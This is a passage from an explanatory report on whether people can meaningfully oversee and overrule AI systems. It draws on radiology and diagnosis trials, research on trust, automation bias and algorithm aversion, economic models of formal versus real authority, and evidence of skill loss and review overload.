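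Vaccaro and colleagues also considered only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished, so there is reason to suspect that 0.53 is too high. They found no clear sign of this problem in the comparison with the better party.

### Doctors with and without AI

Medical experiments show in more detail how doctors improve an AI's answer and how they make it worse. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never received. They judged accuracy against the assessments of a panel of five experienced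 chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their assessments towards them but were no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and overlooking how much its evidence overlapped with their own.

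The radiologists had information the AI lacked. Seeing the clinical history brought their assessments 4 per cent closer to the specialists' standard. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, the AI scored 0.85 at distinguishing X-rays with an abnormality from those without, and an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own assessments would have scored 0.88. The radiologists' knowledge could therefore have improved the result, but giving them the AI's prediction and the final decision did not do so.

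Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, counting a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For a common finding of a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Human judgement becomes worth paying for as mistakes become more serious, which agrees with the arithmetic of costly errors. But the result favours dividing the cases between radiologist and AI over letting the radiologist review the AI's answers.

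These conclusions are a little limited because the radiologists were scored against the panel's judgment. A radiologist who noticed something the panel missed would have been marked wrong. The results still held when the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel was clearly decided.

Doctors using a language model have also done worse than the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but they may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions.

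In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it, but took longer. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a study that tests language models as a source of second opinions, the doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone in that trial either.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports a rarer, two-way comparison. Eleven radiologists assessed scans with and without a model's support, and the model assessed them with and without the radiologists' support. The study measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without the finding.

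| Who gave the answer | Without the other's help | With the other's help |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.698 | 0.743 |
| Model | 0.824 | 0.841 |

Doctors and the model both did better with each other's help, but the team was far more accurate when the model gave the answer. The model's own improvement was small enough to be chance. If it is real, it suggests that a doctor could also contribute by giving her reading to the model and letting it decide, which would give her influence over the result without authority over it.

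Overall accuracy may undervalue the radiologists' decisions. With the model's help they found 89 per cent of positive cases, up from 80 and close to the model's 92. They correctly cleared 57 per cent of negative cases, up from 52 but far below the model's 73. Doctors who consider a missed tumour much worse than a false alarm might accept many false alarms in order to miss few tumours. Whether they were right depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

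### Should the person judge before seeing the AI's answer?

A hospital could ask the doctor to record her own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. She would have to think about the case herself, and the hospital would have a record of her unaided accuracy. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with others in four medical studies, each with a simulated or real AI adviser. The figures are percentages of correct diagnoses.

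| Arrangement | Knee MRI | Heart tracings | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees the AI's answer, then decides | 84 | 82 | – | – |
| Person judges, sees the AI's answer, then decides | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| A second person judges if the AI disagrees with the first | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |
| Person alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |

Only the knee and heart studies compared both orders, and in both studies people did better when they saw the AI's answer first. When people judged first, the team was less accurate than the AI alone in three of the four studies. In the knee study, the team that judged first was only one point more accurate than people working alone, which suggests the radiologists made little use of the AI's advice.

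The size of the difference between the orders is uncertain. The 14 radiologists in the knee study used each order on a different half of the scans, and one half may have been harder. In the heart study, the researchers used only 20 tracings and randomly divided 44 people into two groups, one of which may have been more skilled.

The arrangement with a second reader did best in three studies. The first person judges without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI agrees, the answer stands. If it disagrees, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority wins. When two options are available, a person with accuracy H and an AI with accuracy A should together achieve

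H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H,

provided their errors are independent. The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the AI and the second person outvote a mistaken first person, and where the two people outvote a mistaken AI. With the knee study's values of 0.76 and 0.80, the formula gives 87 per cent, the same as the result in the table. With the weaker readers of the heart tracings it gives 64 per cent, less than the AI alone, because a second reader who is right barely half the time is a poor judge of disagreements.

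In this arrangement the AI has the initiative to call for another opinion, and no individual has the final say. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by recombining answers that people had already given, so nobody worked this way. Their margins of error for this arrangement depend on how many simulations they ran, which they could increase at will, so the margins don't show how much the result would vary with other doctors or cases.

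Other experiments have found less difference between the orders. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 of their radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it, and found no sign across their experiments that order affected the quality of diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which doctors consulted a version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own diagnosis. *AI Consilium* reports that doctors in both groups did better than those using conventional resources such as reference works, but again they did not necessarily do better than the AI alone. The groups also differed in that doctors who judged first always received a comparison of their reasoning with the AI's, whereas for the others it was optional.

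A study that has doctors judge first can also produce a figure that is easy to mistake for h. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their own wrong diagnoses after seeing an AI's suggestions. That figure measures how much the AI helped the doctors. To find h, researchers would have to count how many of the AI's wrong answers the doctors corrected.

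If judging first makes people hold on to their own answers, it should raise both h and f. When the AI is accurate and all errors are equally serious, the extra right answers people spoil will usually outnumber the extra errors they correct. Judging first could still be worthwhile where a few of the AI's errors would be disastrous, but average accuracy would not show that benefit.

### Testing a veto for exceptional cases

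In the medical experiments above, doctors answered every case they received, rather than changing the AI's answer only when it looked dangerous, as in the overdose example. Most of the experiments also scored each case separately in a short series and did not track what happened to patients afterwards or how doctors' habits changed.

A short series of cases is especially unsuited to studying rare errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, has since added an experiment in which 101 doctors each handled two cases with GPT-5.4 through a dedicated chat window. If the AI makes a certain kind of error once in 1,000 cases, those 202 cases would probably not include one. Researchers would need some 30,000 cases to observe about 30 such errors.

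Hospital records are large enough, but they seldom show whether the doctor or the AI was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. A one-day experiment would have missed this change, but the falling rate alone does not show whether they were rejecting fewer false alarms or fewer real clots.

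The follow-up results are just as hard to interpret. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54 per cent of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots, and patients who had another scan may differ from those who did not.

Because severe errors are rare, researchers could plant known ones among the AI's answers and count how many of them people catch. Margondai and colleagues recommend that employers do this to check whether staff are approving answers without reading them. To estimate the value of a veto, researchers would also have to count the sound answers that people block. They would need to keep the planted errors rare, because a doctor who meets an overdose in one of every 20 plans will read more carefully than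 one who meets it in one of every 1,000.

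## Can people tell when to accept and when to overrule?

A doctor who can overrule an accurate AI improves on it only if she corrects a far larger share of its wrong answers than she overrules of its right ones. She therefore has to judge which answers are wrong without knowing the correct ones. Engineers began studying this as a question of trust decades before today's language models.

### Trust and reliance

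*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as signing a draft or leaving an autopilot on. People tend to rely on what they trust, but not always. A doctor may trust the dosing software and still not use it because it takes too long to open. Another may distrust it but accept its dose anyway because forty patients are waiting. A survey of how much doctors trust the software therefore can't show how often they accept its mistakes.

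Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. If the software gets nine doses in ten right and the doctor expects roughly that accuracy, her trust is well calibrated. She overtrusts it if she expects it to be nearly perfect, and distrusts it if she expects it to be wrong half the time.

Resolution is how finely her trust follows differences in the system's ability. Suppose the software is right for 98 per cent of patients with routine infections and 60 per cent of those with failing kidneys, but she expects 92 and 88 per cent. If four in five patients have routine infections, her overall expectation is almost right. But she will check both kinds of plan with nearly the same care, although the plans for patients with failing kidneys are wrong 20 times as often.

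Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A doctor with high functional specificity may trust the software's check for drug interactions but not its dose calculation. A doctor with high temporal specificity trusts the software less while the laboratory's data feed is down, and her trust recovers when the feed returns.

### Scoring accepted and rejected advice

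The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's. Another measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which she changes her answer to match the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far she moves towards the AI's figure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not show whether she was right to begin with or how the advice changed her answer.

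Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers have people answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two scores that use the cases where one of the two was right at first and the other wrong:

relative AI reliance = the share of cases in which she switches, when the AI is right and she was wrong

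relative self-reliance = the share of cases in which she keeps her answer, when she was right and the AI is wrong

An invented example shows why both are necessary. Two doctors each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that gets 80 right. Each doctor's initial answers, given before seeing the AI's advice, differ from the AI's on 40 questions. The AI is right on 30 of these and the doctor on 10.

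| | Out of | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer | 30 | 23 (77%) | 18 (60%) |
| Keeps her own right answer | 10 | 9 (90%) | 4 (40%) |
| Final answer agrees with the AI | 100 | 84 | 84 |
| Final answer is right | 100 | 82 | 72 |

Both doctors accept the AI's advice on 24 of the 40 disagreements. But Doctor A gets slightly more questions right than the AI, while Doctor B would have got eight more right by always accepting its advice. Her two scores add up to 100 per cent, the same total she could expect from switching on 24 disagreements at random. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two scores into one ratio by dividing the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. The ratio is 7.7 for Doctor A and 1 for Doctor B, who accepts both at the same rate.

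Even if the doctor judged every disagreement with the AI correctly, she would get only 90 of the 100 questions right. On the other ten, she and the AI made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. The share of the AI's errors she corrects depends on how often she is right when it is wrong and how often she then keeps her answer. Doctor A starts with the right answer on half of the AI's 20 errors and keeps it nine times in ten, so she corrects 45 per cent of them.

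### Accepting wrong answers

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is evidence against it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automatic navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (2026) mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers, and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

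Notorious accidents show that people sometimes defer with disastrous results, but not how often. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured the rate with puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

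In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles, and 238 of them could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and with equal confidence. People opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles.

| | Share of puzzles |
|---|---|
| Answered correctly without an assistant | 45.8% |
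| Answered correctly when the assistant would give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Answered correctly when the assistant would give the wrong answer | 31.5% |
| Right advice followed, if they consulted it | 92.7% |
| Wrong advice followed, if they consulted it | 79.8% |

People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers (77 versus 65 out of 100), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

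Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without examining it. The 79.8 per cent figure probably overstates how often this happened. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach unaided, and those without an assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some people who "followed" the assistant may therefore have made the mistake before they opened the chat. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm, because it compares randomly assigned groups. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to examine it, since they may have considered the assistant's reasoning and found it convincing.

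The participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They overrode 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of 2.8. Not every override of a wrong answer led to the right one, so they corrected errors at no more than 2.8 times the rate at which they spoiled right answers. By the earlier arithmetic, overriding at these rates could improve on an assistant that is right half the time, but not on one that is right more than about 73 per cent of the time.

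People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In an older experiment that Lee and See cite, however, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53 per cent of its failures, against 19 per cent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, though they say this needs more research. A general inclination to trust machines is therefore a doubtful basis for choosing who should supervise one.

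### Rejecting right answers

People also turn down machines that are better than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to use application files to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions with smaller errors. The first experiment randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, one made 15 predictions themselves and saw those results, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

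People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though they would have earned $1.78 on average with its predictions and only $1.38 with their own. They were also less confident in the model. Those who saw only its results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for those who had seen no results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

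The same thing happened when people predicted which US states had the most airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own predictions cannot be the whole explanation. Across five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both the model's results and the human's saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

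Giving people a little control largely removed this reluctance. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), the same researchers had 288 people predict 20 school students' ranks in a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants knew that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 points on average.

| If they chose the model, they could | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
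| Move each prediction by up to 10 points | 76% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |

People who could move each of the model's predictions by up to ten points moved them by an average of only 4.7. People who could change the predictions were also more accurate than people who could only use the model unchanged or not use it. In later experiments, the size of the permitted change made little difference to how many people chose the model. Those who could adjust it stayed more confident in it after it made mistakes. In the long run, they did better with limited adjustments than with unlimited ones.

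The right to overrule can therefore improve the result even if people use it badly. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments made an algorithm's forecasts worse. But if people would otherwise reject a good model outright, letting them make its predictions slightly worse does less harm than losing the model. A company could also exploit this finding to win acceptance for a system by giving users a control that hardly affects what it does. Those users might feel they had more authority than they did.

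Differences between the experiments help reconcile automation bias with algorithm aversion. In the forecasting experiments, people who could not modify the model had to accept or reject it for a whole set of predictions before seeing any of them, so they could not accept its good predictions and reject its bad ones. They also had no way to check a prediction about a student's future, whereas anyone who doubts an answer for the price of the ball can check it by adding the two prices. Most of the people solving puzzles never learned which of the assistant's answers were wrong, so they had less reason to lose trust in it.

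### Feedback, explanations and answering first

In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, so they had a reason to check the assistant. They also told this group immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right, so they could learn from mistakes.

| When they consulted the assistant | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
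|---|---|---|
| Overrode a wrong answer | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Overrode a right answer | 12.4% | 7.8% |

People rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, as a remedy should make them do. A warning not to trust the assistant might instead have made them override more answers of both kinds. The ratio of the rejection rate for wrong answers to the rate for right ones rose from 1.6 to 5.4. At 5.4, people's overrides would improve on an assistant that is right up to about 84 per cent of the time, assuming that people behaved the same way with a better assistant and that every override of a wrong answer produced the right one. People still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. Feedback may be harder to provide outside an experiment, since a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was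 right, or never find out.

The system can also supply explanations before anyone knows the outcome, but in these experiments they were not enough to keep people from following wrong answers. The assistant gave a short rationale with every answer, and people without payment or feedback still followed about four-fifths of the wrong ones. The experiments had no version without rationales for comparison, so the explanations may have helped a little or made things worse.

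According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, people rely too much on accurate systems especially when they cannot tell whether the advice is correct. An explanation can help only if it contains something easier to check than the answer. Suppose software recommends a dose and explains that it is based on a patient weight of 82 kilograms. A nurse who weighed him at 61 that morning can see the mistake. She would have nothing to check if the explanation were that the dose suits his overall profile, and it might only make a bad dose look carefully chosen.

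Another proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the knee and heart studies described earlier, people who judged first ended up less accurate than those who saw the AI's answer first. But a hospital needs these first answers to calculate the two reliance scores. As a compromise, it could collect them on a random sample of cases, which would show whether a doctor is more like Doctor A or Doctor B without slowing all her work.

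### Displaying the AI's confidence

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer. These scores can be good or bad in two ways, which correspond to Lee and See's calibration and resolution. An AI that is right 66 per cent of the time and always reports 66 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help people tell which answers are wrong. To do that, scores need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this metacognitive sensitivity and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.

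In one experiment, 110 people each completed 100 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. They answered, rated their confidence, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. They learned the correct answer after each trial. Each person worked with one of five AIs, four of which were equally accurate.

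The last column below comes from applying Li and Steyvers' formula for an ideal user to each group's unaided accuracy. This user knows how likely the AI is to be right at each confidence score, follows it when it is more likely to be right than she is, and otherwise keeps her own answer. For simplicity, the calculation treats her as equally likely to be right on every trial.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People alone | People with the AI | Ideal user |
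|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With equally accurate AIs, people got between 67 and 78 per cent right, depending on how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI that was right only 55 per cent of the time helped them as much as the best of the others, and more than the three whose confidence was less informative. People in every group came within four percentage points of the ideal, so in this task they used the AI's confidence well, and the quality of that signal was the main limit on their results.

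The conditions were favourable because the AI's scores meant the same thing throughout and 100 immediate corrections gave people time to learn to interpret them. Each group had only 21 to 23 members, so small differences between the groups may be due to chance. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment does not test whether answering first helps. It does show that people who answer first can still take good advice.

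The gain shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate than the person. Suppose a user is right 53 per cent of the time and the AI has a sensitivity of 0.89. By the same formula, her judgement raises accuracy from the AI's 66 per cent to 75 per cent. If the AI is 95 per cent accurate, an ideal user raises accuracy only to 95.3 per cent. Even the AI's less confident answers are then usually better than hers, so she should almost never overrule it unless she has information it lacks or some errors are much worse than others.

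Real systems vary widely in how informative their confidence is. Li and Steyvers measured this using the probabilities that 102 versions of older open language models, such as Llama-2 and Falcon, assigned to multiple-choice answers. The more accurate models generally had more informative confidence, but confidence also separated right from wrong answers well in some models with low accuracy. A phrase like "I'm fairly sure" in a chatbot's advice is much harder for a user to interpret than these probabilities.

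### When the system changes

An update can suddenly leave a user's trust badly calibrated. The people watching coloured dots could learn what a score of 80 meant because its meaning stayed the same. If a new version reports higher or lower confidence in the same circumstances, what users learned from the old one becomes misleading.

An increase in average accuracy can hide a decrease for some cases. Suppose 90 of every 100 treatment plans are for adults and 10 are for children, and the software gets 90 per cent of both right. An update raises its accuracy to 96 per cent for adults but lowers it to 70 per cent for children. Its overall accuracy still rises, from 90 to 93.4 per cent.

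| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ratio needed before | Ratio needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90% | 96% | 9 | 24 |
| Children | 90% | 70% | 9 | 2.3 |
| All patients | 90% | 93.4% | 9 | 14 |

To raise accuracy, the doctor must exceed the ratio given in the arithmetic of overruling. After the update, she should overrule the software less readily for adults and more readily for children. If she hears only that accuracy has risen to 93 per cent, she will probably overrule it less readily for both groups, and so accept more bad plans for children, which have become more common since the update.

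Uneven ability causes the same problem even when the software hasn't been updated. A colleague who is excellent at calculating adult doses is usually at least competent at children's, so doctors can reasonably judge one skill by the other. Lee and See report that people often respond to computers much as they do to other people, and they may well assume the same of software. But an AI system's success on one task can be a poor guide to its performance on another that looks almost identical. Doctors then need high functional specificity, meaning that they adjust their trust for each task. This takes separate experience of each one, and there may be few cases of the kind that matters most.

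People also learn slowly from experience when errors are rare. If an update doubles the error rate on some task from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance that the doctor will see no errors in her next 50 cases falls from 61 to 36 per cent, so she can infer little from an error-free run about which version she has. If a new version arrives every 50 cases, she may never learn how reliable any of them is. This also assumes that she recognises errors when she sees them.

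Lee and See cite experiments in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while other people's hardly changed. They also note that trust is fragile if it rests only on a machine's record. It is steadier if people also understand how the machine works and what its designers built it to do. That understanding may still apply after an update makes the record out of date, but people will not learn from it that the new version is worse at children's doses.

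A hospital could respond to each major update by having doctors work through past cases with known outcomes before they use the new version on patients. The cases could include some that the new version gets wrong, and doctors could see the correct answer after each one. The puzzle and dot experiments both suggest that people can learn from this kind of feedback, although neither tested it after an update. The hospital would need separate results for adults and children, and enough notice from the supplier to run the exercise. If the supplier can change the software without asking the hospital or its doctors, what doctors have learned about when to overrule it could become outdated at any time.

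## Does a person keep real authority after giving up the work?

A doctor can keep her right to overrule treatment plans even if a software update leaves her less able to judge them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's board has formal authority over its managers' projects, but it often approves whatever they propose because the managers know far more about the projects.

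### What the right to decide is worth

In the model, a person and an agent can carry out one of several projects or none. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that neither would choose one at random. The person has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the agent has probability e. The best project for the person is worth B to her. The agent may prefer a different one, which on average gives the person only a share s of B.

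If the person is a doctor and the agent is the software that drafts her treatment plans, there are four possible situations:

| Who has worked out the options | Probability | Value to the doctor if she has the final say | Value to the doctor if the software has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | E × e | B | sB |
| Only the doctor | E × (1 − e) | B | B |
| Only the software | (1 − E) × e | sB | sB |
| Neither | (1 − E) × (1 − e) | 0 | 0 |

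When only the software knows the options, the doctor signs its plan, because sB is better than nothing. She has the formal authority and the software has the real authority. Her right to decide changes the result only when both know the options, so if nothing else changes, it is worth

E × e × (1 − s) × B.

Suppose e is 0.9 and s is 0.8. If the doctor works out the options half the time, her formal authority is worth 0.09B per plan. If she does so one time in 20, it is worth 0.009B, although she still has all the same rights.

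She may have good reasons to let E fall. Working out the options herself gets her B, while relying on the software gets her e × s × B on average, so she gains (1 − e × s) × B by doing the work, before subtracting the effort. With s at 0.8, that gain is 0.6B if the software succeeds half the time but only 0.28B if it succeeds nine times in ten. A busy doctor could therefore sensibly check the weaker system's plans but sign the stronger system's plans without reading them.

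The average share s can hide rare disasters like the overdose described earlier. It can be 0.8 because every plan is slightly worse than ideal, or because 98 plans in 100 are ideal and each of the other two does nine times as much harm as an ideal plan does good.

### Does giving up authority buy initiative?

Keeping formal authority never makes the person worse off if effort stays the same. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving it up is that an agent nobody can overrule has more to gain from learning about the projects. Let b be the agent's benefit from its own favourite project, and t the share of b that it gets from the person's favourite. Learning about the projects is worth (1 − E) × b to the agent if the person decides, and (1 − t × E) × b if the agent decides. With E at 0.5 and t at 0.8, delegation raises this from 0.5b to 0.6b.

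The person gains from giving up the final say only if doing so increases the agent's initiative enough. With E at 0.5 and s at 0.8, she can expect 0.5B + 0.4eB if she keeps the final say and 0.5B + 0.3eB if she gives it up. Delegation therefore has to raise e by more than a third, such as from 0.3 to above 0.4. If e is already 0.9, it cannot rise that much.

This part of the model fits employees better than software. A hospital can set its software to draft a plan for every patient, however often doctors overrule it. Another of Aghion and Tirole's reasons for delegating is that a say in decisions makes a job more attractive, but a hospital doesn't have to attract software.

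The model's account of the person still applies when the subordinate is an AI agent. She has less reason to investigate as the agent improves, and she is more likely to approve a proposal without examining it if she supervises many agents or the decision is urgent. Her aims can also differ from the agent's, though not for the same reason they differ from an employee's. An employee may favour a project that helps his career, while software may optimise a target that only approximates what patients need. The model assumes that she knows s, but a doctor has to estimate it and learns little about it from plans she signs without reading.

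### When the person has to make the effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to a human employee and an AI that both work for an organisation. The employee now has to be motivated, while the AI looks for the organisation's best option without effort. Suppose a hospital can give the final say to either a doctor or an AI, and the AI finds the hospital's best plan with probability q. The doctor looks harder for a plan if she has the final say, because the AI cannot overrule what she finds. She makes less effort as q rises, whoever has the final say, because the AI is more likely to supply a plan without her.

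The next table uses the paper's simplest formula for the cost of effort and assumes that the doctor's favourite plan gives the hospital 80 per cent of the best possible result, and that the hospital's favourite plan is worth 80 per cent as much to the doctor as her own.

| AI finds the best plan (q) | Doctor finds her plan, if she decides | Doctor finds her plan, if the AI decides | Hospital's result, if she decides | Hospital's result, if the AI decides |
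|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | – | 0.80 | – |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 44% | 30% | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 28% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.91 |

An AI that succeeds half the time leaves the hospital worse off than having no AI, because the doctor relies on it and puts less effort into looking herself. The hospital benefits only if the AI succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time when the doctor decides, or more than 75 per cent when the AI decides. The doctor's effort falls less if she keeps the final say, but it still falls.

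Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or one whose choices its staff dislike, so that the staff keep working. That would be hard to justify in a hospital, where patients would suffer from any errors the doctor missed. Their model may also understate the danger of inattention. The AI in it makes no recommendation when it has not worked out the options, whereas a language model can propose a harmful plan as confidently as a good one.

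### Losing the practice

A doctor who has stopped looking closely can start again tomorrow if she still has the skill. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" describes the slower loss of skill itself. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, leaving the operator least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

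When automation takes over tasks, the operator loses practice at them. Suppose a doctor used to set 4,000 doses a year, and software now sets all but one in 200. She now sets 20 a year, probably the most unusual ones, so her cases are harder and she has far less recent experience to draw on. A doctor who trained before the software arrived at least has old experience. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills they need to supervise the AI.

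A modest loss of skill can cancel the benefit of giving a person the final say. In the earlier example, a doctor who corrected half of an AI's errors raised accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent. If she loses practice and corrects only 40 per cent of the errors, and nothing else changes, the team is no more accurate than the AI alone.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss in colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. At centres in Poland, doctors working without AI found these growths in a smaller share of examinations after the centres introduced AI than before. The comparison is useful because it measures doctors working alone, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could also have lowered the rate. The results also don't show whether doctors lost skill or became less vigilant. A doctor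 who is used to AI marking growths on the screen may still recognise a growth but search less carefully without the markers.

Other evidence of skill loss is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but this does not show that they write worse without one. To the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but to learn how quickly skills fade, researchers would need to test the same people without AI repeatedly over months or years.

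### More proposals than people can read

A supervisor can keep all her skill and still lose real authority if she has too much to review. In slides on machine authority from *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) asks what happens if human judgement gets worse as people monitor more situations. Software companies now offer some evidence, because AI has sharply increased the amount of code their staff must review.

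*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

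| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares suggest that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Human reviewers did more work in total but examined a smaller share of the company's output. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically, so people gave up some formal authority as well.

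A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it and found nothing to criticise. After adjusting for size, author and month, He and colleagues found that reviewers wrote about 9 per cent more comments on pull requests labelled as AI-written than on others. The AI-written ones also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to adoption. At least some of the people who reviewed this code were evidently still paying attention.

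The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals don't capture undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain. The findings also come from a single company that placed no limits on staff use of AI tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and in the load on reviewers.

### Approval by habit

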